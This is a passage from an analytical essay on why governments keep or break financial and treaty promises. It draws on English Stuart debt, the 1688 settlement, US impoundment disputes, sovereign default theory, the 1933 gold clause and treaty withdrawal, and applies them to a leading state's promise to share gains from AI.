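The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, usually spent more than they received. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) describes how the kings covered part of the gap with forced loans, sometimes imprisoning people who refused to lend. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. After a year he paid the interest but kept the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent in 1624, and did not repay the lenders until 1628.

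James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to sell only a fixed number. He sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. A government could similarly reduce the value of citizens' shares in an AI fund by issuing new shares to its supporters.

The most famous default came in 1672, when Charles II suspended repayment of more than £1 million of short-term debt. Historians call this the *Stop of the Exchequer*, after the royal treasury. The Crown replaced the lenders' notes with long-term loans, and in 1688 it still owed them much of the interest. But Charles spared debt that Parliament had authorised, as Cox (2012) points out in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* So even before 1688, a loan was safer if Parliament had approved it.

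### The settlement of 1688 and the case for it

In 1688 the Dutch prince William of Orange replaced James II with support from both English parties, and over the following years Parliament set new terms for the Crown. The king could not raise taxes or keep a peacetime army without Parliament's consent, and he lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Parliament began to audit his spending and reserved revenue from particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 the subscribers to a loan of £1.2 million formed the Bank of England, which managed the government's loan accounts. If the government had stopped paying the Bank, it would have had trouble drawing on its current loans.

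North and Weingast's argument for why this made the Crown trustworthy runs roughly as follows:

1. A king who is desperate for money, especially in a war, may gain more by breaking a promise than he loses in reputation.
2. After 1688 the king could not change the terms of a loan without Parliament's consent.
3. Parliament represented wealthy people, including lenders, who would lose from a default.
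4. Parliament would therefore refuse its consent, and lenders who knew this would lend more and charge less.

Their figures show a large change:

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6–30%, short-term only |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3%, long-term |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5%, long-term |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3%, long-term |

Debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national income in 1688 to about 40 per cent in 1697. Prices rose by less than a quarter in that time, so inflation explains little of the increase. But the first long-term loans, in 1693, were expensive, at 14 per cent interest.

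### Did Parliament want the loans repaid?

Most members of both houses were landowners, and few had lent the government money, so many could have gained from a default that allowed lower taxes on land. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, argues that party politics kept them from defaulting. Financiers held only 10 to 15 per cent of seats in the House of Commons, but most supported the Whigs, whose landowning members wanted their votes on religion, the royal succession and war with France. In return, the Whig landowners voted to repay the debt, and between 1708 and 1710 they raised the tax on their own land. The Tories opposed both the growing debt and the land tax.

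Lenders worried when the Tories gained power, as we would expect if Stasavage is right. In 1710 Queen Anne appointed a Tory government and the Tories won a landslide in the Commons. Bank of England stock fell by 20 per cent between July and early November, and the government had to pay more for long-term loans. In 1711 it converted short-term navy debts into shares in the new South Sea Company without giving the holders a choice. North and Weingast's list of selected loans includes none between 1707 and 1721.

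Rates fell again after the Whigs returned in 1715. Stasavage estimates that rates were about 2 percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did. His estimate rests on few loans, and peace also made borrowing cheaper after 1713. But England had been at war since 1702, so the war doesn't easily explain why rates rose in 1710.

A *veto player*, meaning anyone who can block a change, therefore protects a promise only if they want it kept. In France in 1715, one proposal to limit royal power was even meant to make it easier to repudiate the government's debts. But a single veto player who does want the promise kept may be enough. From 1701 to 1708 the Whigs lacked a majority in the Commons but held the House of Lords, where they could probably block an attack on the Bank's privileges, and the government could still borrow fairly cheaply. The queen later ended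 that protection by creating twelve Tory peers, much as Poland's government gained control of a court by adding judges.

### Why did interest rates stay high for so long?

The economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that England kept paying a higher risk premium than the best continental borrowers for about forty years after the Revolution. They concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional reform in the short run. If lenders took decades to fully trust Parliament, other countries are unlikely to trust a new AI-sharing institution within a few years, and they may not have much longer than that before the power shift.

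Cox replies that interest rates are a poor measure of trust in a king. A higher rate gives him more reason to default, so a nervous lender will mostly lend less, or for a shorter time. A loan that nobody will make also has no rate to observe. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693, but had £1.2 million in 1695 and £29.6 million in 1715.

His reply is more convincing about access to credit than about its price. People who had refused to make long-term loans began to make them, but they still charged interest that reflected a considerable risk. Even the 8 per cent interest that the Bank's founders accepted in 1694 makes the government look more trustworthy than it was, because they also received the valuable right to issue banknotes.

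### Why a veto was not enough

Cox also doubts that Parliament gained a real veto over default. If a tax reserved for repaying a loan brought in too little, the Crown and Parliament had to agree on a new tax, and either could cause a default by refusing. A veto cannot make a government act, and paying an AI dividend requires action every year.

He thinks other changes mattered more, above all that Parliament began granting taxes for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life. William received the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for one, four and five years. Cox measures how much this strengthened Parliament. If a revenue *T* will lapse in *n* years, the Crown also has a permanent revenue *P*, and it discounts the future at a rate *r*, then Parliament's threat to let *T* lapse is worth this share of the Crown's income:

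*T* / ((*P* + *T*)(1 + *r*)ⁿ)

William III's income was about £2.9 million a year, and Parliament could cut off £2.2 million of it within a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, Parliament's threat to do so was worth 69 per cent of his income, compared with 7 per cent for James II.

Parliament also gained the power to approve new borrowing. Without that power, a king could borrow first and leave Parliament to choose between a new tax and a default. Parliament found a less risky way to punish the Crown, too. Removing a king risked civil war, and cutting off his money during a war risked defeat, so neither threat was very believable. Parliament could instead threaten to withhold money until the king dismissed the minister responsible. Cox argues that detailed budgets and audits would have been wasted effort without a believable punishment.

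Tax receipts, which had averaged £1.53 million a year from 1665 to 1685, more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. This increase and the sudden appearance of long-term lending support North and Weingast's claim that the Revolution changed what the state could credibly promise. But in addition to Parliament's consent, the state's promises required a party that wanted the debt repaid to hold at least one house, and the Crown to keep coming back for money.

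### What the Crown's need for money contributed

Similar rules had achieved little when the Crown could manage without Parliament's money. In 1624 Parliament banned the sale of monopolies over existing trades, but the Crown evaded the ban as long as it did not depend on parliamentary taxes. In the 1630s new customs duties almost allowed Charles I to govern without calling Parliament.

North and Weingast cite research by John Veitch, who found that medieval kings mostly honoured their debts to individual lenders but sometimes repudiated them when a more plentiful source of money appeared. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale. William III, by contrast, gave up sole control of borrowing in 1693, when he badly needed money for his war with France and one of his customs grants was about to expire.

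AI revenue could put a government back in the position of a king with an income for life, as oil has done for states that hardly tax their people. If AI taxes had no expiry date and only a tenth of revenue needed a vote within the year, Cox's measure would be 9 per cent, close to the figure for James II. A legislature could, while it still has bargaining power, make the AI tax expire every year, as Britain's income tax does. That would not help if the state owned AI companies and funded itself from their profits, because the government would already have the money even if the legislature could demand a vote on how to spend it.

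Force matters as well as money. North and Weingast think the opposition to Charles I would probably have failed if he had commanded a standing army to crush the first uprising. Parliament later banned standing armies that it had not approved. Cox explains that, under this ban, a king who meant to use force would have to break the law early, which would give his opponents time to organise. A government that could assemble an AI force secretly, or within days, would give its opponents no such warning.

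### Withheld money in the United States

The US Constitution forbids anyone to take money from the Treasury without an *appropriation*, a law that sets money aside for a purpose. It is less explicit about whether a president may refuse to spend appropriated money, a practice called *impoundment*. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974 after President Nixon impounded funds. According to *Impoundment Control Act*, a guide from the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), the president may ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and may hold the money for 45 days of its session. If Congress does not agree, he has to release it.

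Since January 2025 the Trump administration has withheld far more money than its recent predecessors did. Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump's Illegal Impoundment* lists programmes in which GAO found unlawful withholding in 2025, including electric-vehicle charging, preschool education, disaster relief, libraries and medical research. The National Institutes of Health committed $8 billion less to research grants from February to June 2025 than in the same months of 2024 (The Washington Times, 2025), though some of that money may have been committed later. GAO did not always find against the government. It cleared the Department of Homeland Security on the same day that it faulted the Energy Department (Government Executive, 2025).

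GAO depends largely on agencies to comply voluntarily. In May 2025, the White House budget office told GAO that it would cooperate with investigations only when they did not interfere with the president's agenda. GAO can sue for the release of money, but a spokesperson called this a "last resort" in MeriTalk's *GAO flags ICA violations, remains undecided on lawsuits*. The president also nominates the head of GAO, whose 15-year term ended in December 2025.

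The administration's boldest method is the *pocket rescission*, in which the president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the financial year that it expires before the 45 days are up. In 2025 Trump used the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years to block $4.9 billion of foreign aid. A lower court ruled against him, but the Supreme Court let him keep withholding about $4 billion while the case continued. It thought the aid groups probably had no right to sue under the 1974 act, and it gave heavy weight to the president's authority over foreign affairs, according to *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026). The Court did not decide whether the method was legal.

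On 25 September 2026, five days before the financial year ended, Trump did the same with about $810 million of mostly domestic spending. The House of Representatives was away until after the November election. Four days later, GAO told Congress in a letter titled *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* that the president could not lawfully hold the money past its expiry date. Six states sued, as did groups that receive the money. Scholtes, Dumay and Cheney (2026) report in *Barrage of lawsuits targets Trump's funding cancellation* that a federal judge temporarily kept $56 million for housing support from expiring.

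By early October no court had upheld a pocket rescission on its merits. In *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities expected the new lawsuits to take a long time and urged Congress to restore the money in its end-of-year session. Judges had also ruled against the government on other withheld funds, including, in September, those for teacher-training grants and education research (Lieberman 2026, *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule*).

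### Why Congress has struggled to respond

Congress has the budgets and audits that Parliament won after 1688, but it lacks Parliament's easy way of punishing officials, a simple vote of no confidence. To remove a budget director, Congress has to impeach him, and conviction requires two thirds of the Senate. In summer 2025 Senate Democrats tried something close to Parliament's old method, offering quicker votes on Trump's nominees if he released research grants and foreign aid. He called this "political extortion" and refused, although more than 140 nominees were waiting for a vote.

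Party loyalty has mattered too, as Stasavage's account would predict. Republicans controlled both houses and did little to defend their own appropriations. Their Senate leader, John Thune, said in September 2026 that many of them agreed with some of the proposed cuts, though he expected litigation over the method.

Congress also faces a difficulty that Parliament did not. The Stuart kings wanted to spend, so Parliament could hurt them by refusing money. A president who wants to cut a programme loses nothing if Congress refuses to fund it, so Congress has to withhold money for something the president does want, such as the armed forces or immigration enforcement, and that may hurt its members' own voters. A legislature would face the same difficulty with any government that stopped paying a promised AI dividend, because that government would want to keep the money.

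### A yearly payment abroad

Suppose the United States promised another country $5 billion a year out of its AI gains, and Congress had to appropriate the money each year. The House, the Senate and the president would normally all have to agree. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing in any year, the chance of payment that year would be 0.9³, or 73 per cent. The chance of five payments in a row would be 21 per cent.

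Now suppose that a permanent law provided the money, so that all three would have to agree to stop it. With the same odds, the chance of repeal each year would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The true difference is smaller, because one party often controls all three and their decisions are then not independent. Still, having several veto players makes a permanent payment safer and a yearly one more fragile, so much depends on the outcome when they don't agree, which Stasavage calls the *reversion point*. American law already provides permanently for interest on the national debt.

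A permanent appropriation would not stop a majority in Congress from cancelling it. In July 2025 Congress lawfully cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid that it had approved earlier. A permanent appropriation also would not stop a president from withholding the money, although he could not use a pocket rescission on funds with no expiry date.

Domestic recipients have some advantages in resisting this. Six state governments sued for domestic money in 2026, whereas the aid groups that sued in 2025 had to overcome the president's special authority over foreign affairs. The cases are at an early stage, so they are weak evidence of how courts will finally rule. English financiers could protect their loans with a tenth of the seats in the Commons because a larger party needed their support. A foreign country would need domestic allies whose support was needed in the same way.

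## Why governments repay their debts

Banks have lent to foreign governments for centuries, usually without the kind of allies in parliament that the English Crown's lenders had after 1688. Sovereign debt, the money a state owes, is the closest everyday case of a promise that nobody can force a state to keep. The state borrows now, promises to repay later, and would be richer on the due date if it kept the money. A promise to share the gains from AI is similar, except that the state receives other people's cooperation instead of a loan.

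Eaton and Gersovitz (1981) point out in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* that a government can refuse to pay its creditors and keep everything it owns. They call an explicit refusal to pay as agreed a *repudiation*, and use *default* for any failure to honour the agreement, even a temporary one. They treat nearly all non-payment as a choice, because a government could almost always find the money by giving up something else.

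Governments have often chosen not to pay. *Sovereign Defaults and Debt Restructurings* counts eight French and six Spanish defaults from the sixteenth century through the eighteenth. By the end of 1935, Latin American borrowers had stopped paying full interest on 77 per cent of the dollar loans that Americans held.

### Repaying in order to borrow again

Eaton and Gersovitz argue that governments repay mainly because they expect to need another loan. A country might borrow after a crop failure and repay after a good harvest. If it refuses to repay, lenders cut it off, and it can't borrow when crops fail again.

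In this invented example, a country's income alternates between 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones. It borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 10.5 in the next good year. Benefit is measured as the logarithm of what the country can spend, as in Drexler's argument, so extra money adds more benefit in bad years. The government gives next year's benefit 80 per cent of the weight it gives this year's.

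Repaying cuts spending from 120 to 109.5, a loss of 0.092. The next loan will raise spending from 80 to 90, a gain of 0.118, which is worth 0.094 today, so the government narrowly prefers to repay. If it had borrowed 20, the loss from repaying would be 0.192 and the next loan would be worth 0.179 today, so it would not repay. Lenders who understand this will lend at most a little under 13. Banks do set such ceilings, and Morgan Guaranty had limits for each country by the late 1960s.

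The ceiling depends on how badly the country will need credit later. If income varied only between 105 and 95, the government would default on a loan of any size. Lenders can't solve this by charging a defaulter a higher rate on new loans, because a government that doesn't intend to repay doesn't care about the rate. Eaton and Gersovitz add that a fast-growing country may have less reason to repay, since it may never need to borrow again. A state that expects to grow rich from AI is an extreme case.

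### Could a defaulter save instead?

Bulow and Rogoff (1988) argue in *Sovereign Debt* that the threat to stop lending is not enough by itself to make a government repay. A government that defaults can put the money it owed into a foreign bank and draw on it in bad years. In the invented example, it would keep the 10.5 it owes, invest it at 5 per cent, and withdraw about 11 the following year.

| What the country does | Spending in good years | Spending in bad years |
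|---|---|---|
| Neither borrows nor saves | 120 | 80 |
| Borrows and repays | 109.5 | 90 |
| Defaults, then saves 10.5 in each good year | 109.5 | 91 |

Defaulting leaves the country better off in every bad year and no worse off in good ones. Lenders can foresee this, so they never make the first loan.

Real harvests don't alternate so neatly, but Bulow and Rogoff show that a country can insure against the uncertainty. After defaulting, it can buy a contract that pays out when its income falls, and the seller doesn't need to trust the country because it pays in advance. They prove the general case by showing that when a country's debt is near its highest level relative to the value of its future income, the country can stop paying and use the money it would have repaid to buy insurance at least as good as its lenders were providing. This holds for any highest level above zero, so a reputation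 for repaying can't support any lending.

Eaton and Gersovitz partly anticipated this problem. They thought creditors might confiscate a defaulter's savings abroad, so the defaulter would have to hold gold, which earns no interest. Bulow and Rogoff agree that creditors may do this, but in that case the borrower repays mainly because it fears seizure, not to protect its reputation.

Their result assumes a small country, many competing lenders, and foreign courts that will make banks and insurers honour the defaulter's savings. A very large state could not move its savings abroad without affecting interest rates. They also accept that a default might damage a country's standing in other dealings, for example by setting off a trade war, and that fear of this could make some lending possible.

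The historical evidence is mixed. Bulow and Rogoff cite studies from 1987 which found that poor countries' access to credit did not seem to depend on their past repayment. *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933* (Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin, 2015) summarises later work which found that defaulters do lose access, for about five years on average in one study. This doesn't settle the dispute, because lenders might shut out a defaulter either because they no longer trust it or because old creditors would seize whatever it raised.

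### What this means for a state made rich by AI

A state with large AI revenues could cover bad years from its own savings, so it would not need Bulow and Rogoff's foreign insurers. But it might badly need lenders while it was still building data centres and power stations. Creditors would then have some influence before the gains arrived, when the state had little to share, and much less afterwards.

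Bulow and Rogoff also show that when creditors can punish a country directly, its debt can't exceed the present value of all the penalties they could impose from now on. Suppose those who hold a promise from the leading state could impose penalties worth 2 a year on it for as long as it refused to pay. At 5 per cent interest, those penalties are worth 42 today, so the state could credibly owe up to 42. If everyone expects the penalty to halve each year as the state pulls ahead, the penalties are worth less than 4 today, even though this year's penalty is still 2. The power shift problem therefore limits what a state can credibly promise well before the shift is complete.

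### Gunboats and trade

Governments have sometimes used force to collect debts owed to their citizens, as when Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902. But a 1929 survey by Madden and Nadler, cited by Eaton and Gersovitz, found that this was rare even in that era. A government that used force had to bear the cost of a war on behalf of a few bondholders. The threat of force could still be enough to put a debtor's finances under foreign control. The economic historians Kris Mitchener and Marc Weidenmier found that borrowing costs fell sharply after creditors took such control, which suggests that investors thought it made repayment more likely.

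Creditors can also punish a defaulter without force, by disrupting its trade. Banks can refuse to handle its payments or finance its imports, as reportedly happened to Iran in the autumn of 1979. Bulow and Rogoff think lost trade may be the main cost of repudiation. The state leading in AI might be hard to punish this way, because other countries would probably want access to its AI more than it wanted most of their goods. Suppliers of chips or minerals that it couldn't replace would have more leverage.

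### Lawsuits in foreign courts

Until the 1970s, sovereign immunity blocked most lawsuits by creditors. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* notes that economists have not always noticed the later retreat from absolute immunity. An American law of 1976 and a British one of 1978 allow a state to waive its immunity when it borrows. Bulow (2002) wanted the United States and Britain to repeal these provisions for developing countries, so that those countries' own courts would normally decide disputes about their debts.

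A foreign court can put strong pressure on a government to repay, as it did with Argentina. Argentina defaulted in 2001, and most of its creditors later accepted large losses, but a few investment funds refused and sued in New York. The judge forbade Argentina to pay the creditors who had settled unless it also paid the funds. Any bank that passed on the money would have broken his order, so in 2014 the payments stopped and Argentina defaulted again. A new government paid the funds billions of dollars in 2016.

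The judge had this power because Argentina had borrowed under New York law and its payments passed through banks he could control. The United States borrows in its own currency, under its own law and largely through its own banks, so no foreign judge has similar power over it. A weaker party could ask a leading state to make its payments through a bank in a third country, but the bank could withhold only money the state was still sending.

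### A reputation for character

The political scientist Michael Tomz defends a different version of the reputation argument. In his 2007 book *Reputation and International Cooperation*, he argues that investors don't know whether a government will pay even in hard times, only in good times, or rarely, so they learn from its record. New borrowers pay higher interest, and the extra charge shrinks as they build a record of repayment.

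Tomz's argument fits the 1930s fairly well. Argentina's national government kept paying while most of Latin America defaulted. Tomz points out that it paid its American creditors as well as its British ones, though the Americans had much less power over its trade. This counts against the view of many historians that Argentina paid because it feared losing the British market. He also doubts that gunboats did much to enforce loans, and finds that the blockade of Venezuela had more to do with other claims than with unpaid bonds.

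In Tomz's account, investors learn most about a government in hard times, because one that pays its debts during a depression shows it will give up a lot to keep its word. No government has a record of repaying debts while it held overwhelming AI power, so a weaker party could infer little from a government's past payments about how it would behave with that power. The weaker party might also learn little about the government's successors, which is the type shift problem. And a good reputation among investors motivates a state only if it wants their money.

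### Creditors who vote, and banks that would fail

Governments owe much of their debt to their own citizens, who have other ways to protect their claims. Stasavage (2003) extends his argument about the Whigs to eighteenth-century France. He suggests that English-style institutions would probably not have made French promises to repay more credible, because French creditors lacked the allies they needed to make use of such institutions.

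Cox, in *Sovereign credibility and public revenue*, separates the threat of punishment from the power to block a change in the law. Let *P* be the chance that a government can't rewrite a promise on its own. If it can't, investors expect to receive *V*ᵣ, and if it can, they expect *V*ₘ. The promise is then worth

*P* × *V*ᵣ + (1 − *P*) × *V*ₘ.

For instance, if a bound government would pay 100, an unbound one would pay 10, and *P* is 0.8, the promise is worth 82. Creditors with blocking power raise *P*, whereas creditors who can only punish raise *V*ₘ. Overwhelming AI power would push *V*ₘ towards zero, and would also reduce *P* if the government could ignore its parliament.

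A default can also ruin a country's banks, which usually hold a lot of their own government's bonds. After Greece cut the value of its bonds in 2012, it had to rescue its largest banks. This risk can deter a government from defaulting even if no banker threatens it. But a government with large AI revenues could afford a rescue, or might no longer depend on private banks.

Governments sometimes default on debts to their own citizens. In their 2009 history *This Time Is Different*, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff counted at least 68 defaults on domestic debt between 1800 and 2009, compared with at least 250 on foreign debt. Domestic debt made up nearly two thirds of all public debt in the countries for which they had long records, so governments seem to have been less willing to default on their own citizens. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because domestic defaults leave fewer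 records and governments can also cheat holders of domestic debt through inflation.

### The gold clause

The United States in 1933 is the hardest case for most of these theories, because the world's largest economy broke a promise to its lenders and went on borrowing cheaply. Since the First World War, the Treasury had promised to repay its long-term bonds in gold coin "of the present standard of value". This *gold clause* protected lenders against a fall in the dollar. Most private long-term debts also had one.

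President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to devalue the dollar to raise farm prices during the Great Depression. Devaluation would have increased the dollar amount owed on debts with gold clauses, so on 5 June 1933 Congress cancelled the clauses, including those in the government's own bonds. The cancellation covered about $20 billion of public debt and $100 billion of private debt. In January 1934 Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. Under the clauses, creditors could have claimed $1.69 for each dollar owed, but they received $1. Edwards and colleagues put the loss at 41 per cent.

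John Perry sued for $16,931.25 on a $10,000 bond from 1918. While the Supreme Court was hearing the gold cases in January 1935, Roosevelt told his advisers that he could not accept a defeat. According to The Jackson List's *White House Discussion of the Possibility of Losing in the Supreme Court* (2025), they discussed defying the Court or adding justices to it. Baude (2015) describes a plan to suspend payment on the bonds for 90 days until the government could invoke its immunity. Roosevelt also prepared a speech, quoted in Rauchway's *Compelled to look beyond*, in which he said he felt "compelled to look beyond the letter of the law to the spirit".

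President Roosevelt never had to give the speech he had prepared in case the government lost. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress could not repudiate its own debts, because the power to borrow would then rest on "a vain promise". But he awarded the bondholder, Perry, nothing. He reasoned that Congress had lawfully banned private dealings in gold, so Perry could not have used gold coins even if he had received them, and that Perry had not shown that his $10,000 bought less than before. Justice Harlan Stone agreed with the result, but said more bluntly that the government had used its power over money to make itself immune from liability. Four justices dissented, including James McReynolds, who called the measures a repudiation of national obligations.

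Vladeck suggests in *178. The Gold Clause Cases* that the justices may have heard about Roosevelt's plans or simply shared his fear of economic ruin. To guard against later cases, Roosevelt asked Congress in June 1935 to withdraw its consent to lawsuits over the bonds, and Congress soon did.

### What the default cost the United States

The Treasury had little trouble finding new lenders. Edwards and colleagues compared its auctions in the three years before and after the cancellation. Investors applied for 5.2 times the amount of debt on offer before it and 5.9 times afterwards. The researchers found no significant change after allowing for the type and size of each issue.

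Existing bondholders mostly kept lending to the government too. When their gold-clause bonds fell due or the Treasury called them in early, holders exchanged more than 80 per cent for new bonds without the clause. Edwards and colleagues estimate that losing the clause reduced the share exchanged from about 89 to 82 per cent.

Bonds without a gold clause paid slightly more interest than similar bonds that had one, although Roosevelt had told Congress that the two kinds sold for the same price. The gap averaged 0.04 percentage points over the whole period and 0.08 after the Supreme Court's decision. On $20 billion of debt, 0.08 points comes to about $17 million a year, whereas honouring the clause would have cost the Treasury nearly $14 billion. These figures don't show what the United States would have paid if it had kept its promise. But Treasury yields barely moved in the months after the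 cancellation, so it seems unlikely that breaking the promise raised interest costs by much.

Economists have offered several explanations. One is that investors saw the default as excusable. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck argue that lenders punish unjustified repudiation, but not default in circumstances they had implicitly allowed for. The Depression may have counted as such a circumstance. Edwards and colleagues favour this explanation but also wonder whether bondholders understood that they had lost anything. Consumer prices were lower in 1934 than when Perry's bond was issued, so each dollar he was offered bought more than a dollar had when the government borrowed it.

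In Chicago Booth's *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?*, Randall Kroszner found that some creditors gained. Company bond prices rose by an average of 0.89 per cent on the day of the decision, because investors preferred a smaller claim on a solvent company to a larger claim on a bankrupt one. Government bonds with the gold clause fell, because nobody had doubted that the Treasury could pay.

A leading state that stopped sharing its AI gains could not claim economic hardship as Roosevelt could, so its default would be harder to justify under the excusable-default reading, though it might cite national security instead. The case also shows how a government can get around a carefully drafted promise. The gold clause specified exactly what the Treasury owed, but Congress avoided paying that amount by changing the law on gold. A government that had promised a fifth of AI companies' taxable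 profits could similarly redefine taxable profit.

### Whose power does each reason depend on?

The reasons for repaying differ in whether foreigners or citizens have to be able to hurt the government:

| Reason to repay | Whose power it needs | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Future loans and a good name with investors | Mostly outsiders' | The state no longer needs to borrow |
| Lost trade, lawsuits or force | Outsiders' | The state can do without them or resist them |
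| Creditors who vote or have political allies | Insiders' | The government no longer needs their support |
| Damage to the state's own banks | Neither | The state can replace or rescue the banks |
| A belief that debts should be paid | Neither | People with other beliefs take power |

Foreign creditors can sometimes get the same protection as domestic ones. The economists Fernando Broner, Alberto Martin and Jaume Ventura pointed out in 2010 that if a government is about to default only on foreigners, the foreigners can sell their bonds to its citizens, whom it still wants to pay. A leading state could therefore make its promise to other countries through bonds that anyone may buy, on the same terms as those its own citizens and banks hold.

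This works only if the government can't stop the sales or trace who owned the bonds before. In March 2022, after Western sanctions, Russia decreed that it could pay creditors from "unfriendly" countries in roubles. A state with advanced AI could probably tell its creditors apart even more easily.

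## Ratified treaties, including treaties with much weaker peoples

A government that wants to promise a share to another government, and not just to whoever buys its bonds, will normally sign a treaty. Signing alone usually does not make a country a party, especially to a treaty among many states, as Bradley (2007) explains in *Unratified Treaties, Domestic Politics, and the U.S. Constitution*. The country becomes a party when it *ratifies* the treaty by formally telling the other states that it accepts the obligation. In many democracies, ministers need the legislature's consent to ratify.

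### What ratification adds to a signature

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so a president usually needs votes from the other party, and winning them can require large concessions. *Ratification Premium* recounts how President Obama won approval of New START, an arms treaty with Russia, by agreeing to a major modernisation of America's nuclear weapons.

Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an *executive agreement*, which needs only ordinary majorities in Congress or, on some subjects, no vote. Treaties and executive agreements are equally binding under international law. Martin (2003), in *The President and International Commitments*, argues that presidents sometimes choose a treaty because accepting the harder process shows other states that they intend to comply.

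Suppose other countries' trust is worth 10 to a president who means to keep an agreement, but only 4 to one who means to break it soon. If the burden of winning the Senate's consent is 6 on the same scale, only the first president will seek it, and other countries can tell the two apart. But a few years of cooperation might be all a leading state needs to pull ahead in AI. If that were worth 50 to an insincere government, it would seek consent as readily as a sincere one, and other countries couldn't use ratification to tell them apart.

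Treaties seem to last longer than executive agreements. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko studied 7,966 American agreements in force between 1982 and 2012 and found that the difference remained after he controlled for other factors that might affect duration. He attributes it to how politically demanding the Senate's procedure is. However, an agreement can remain in force while a party ignores it, and presidents may send the Senate the agreements that would have lasted anyway.

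Ratification can also give a treaty force in domestic courts, though not automatically in the United States. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaty obligations bind American courts only if Congress passes a law to carry them out. A treaty also can't appropriate money, so Congress would still have to approve a promised AI payment.

Public ratification may also make a breach embarrassing. Chaudoin (2012) examines a theory that voters punish leaders who break legal commitments. The theory assumes that voters care about consistency, which is doubtful when a breach keeps money at home.

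### How a state can get out

Many treaties contain an exit clause. The Paris climate agreement lets a party give notice of withdrawal once the agreement has been in force for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. The United States gave notice on 27 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025), and its withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. This was the country's second withdrawal under President Trump.

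He then also withdrew the United States from the 1992 climate convention, which underlies the Paris agreement and which the Senate had approved with no votes against. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The United States was therefore still a party when the annual climate talks opened in Turkey in November 2026, but it took no part in the negotiations, according to Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026).

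In 2025 the administration also moved to leave the World Health Organization, UNESCO and the UN Human Rights Council. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 66 bodies, including the climate convention, that Trump ordered the government to leave in January 2026. That number overstates how many legal commitments he gave up. Jean Galbraith points out in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that most of the 66 are informal groups and offices within the UN, not organisations or treaties. She adds that the United States has fallen far behind on its regular UN dues without leaving the UN, though it still has a legal duty to pay them.

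The Constitution doesn't specify whether a president can withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty on his own. The mainstream view, according to Just Security, is that he can if the treaty allows withdrawal and neither the Senate nor Congress has set limits, but the courts have never settled the question. When President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power. Four justices thought the question was political and not one for judges to decide.

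In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* describes this as the first statute of its kind and notes that it conflicts with a 2020 Justice Department opinion. States can also omit the exit clause from a treaty, though the Sino-British Joint Declaration, which promised Hong Kong fifty years of autonomy, has no such clause.

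Congress can also break a treaty by passing a later law that contradicts it, because American courts apply whichever came later. In 1888, despite treaties with China, Congress barred Chinese labourers from returning to the United States after a trip abroad, even if they held official certificates entitling them to re-enter. Chae Chan Ping was at sea with his certificate when the law passed. The Supreme Court upheld his exclusion in 1889, reasoning that a treaty has no higher legal standing than an act of Congress. China could complain of a breach of international law but was too weak to do much about it.

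A leading state could make its treaty promise to share the gains from AI somewhat safer by also enacting it as a statute. Opinio Juris' *Creating Strong International Commitments* (2008) argues that a treaty loses its direct force in domestic law if a president withdraws from it, but legislation behind an agreement remains in force. The president would need Congress to repeal that legislation.

### Do treaties change what states do?

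States comply with most of the treaties they join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept this but suspect it is often because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Agreements that require real change seem to need penalties. Across one set of environmental agreements, the correlation between how much change an agreement required and how much enforcement it provided was 0.74.

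Political scientists have tested the suspicion most thoroughly on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. A country that accepts this article promises not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports. The IMF neither rewards countries for accepting nor punishes them for declining, so any effect should come from the promise itself. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted the article were much less likely to impose restrictions than similar countries that had not.

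Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But the share of future signatories with restrictions had already fallen from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the four years before signing, partly because the IMF urged countries to sign once they had removed their restrictions. Von Stein concludes that the treaty mostly screens for governments already inclined to comply and does little to constrain them afterwards.

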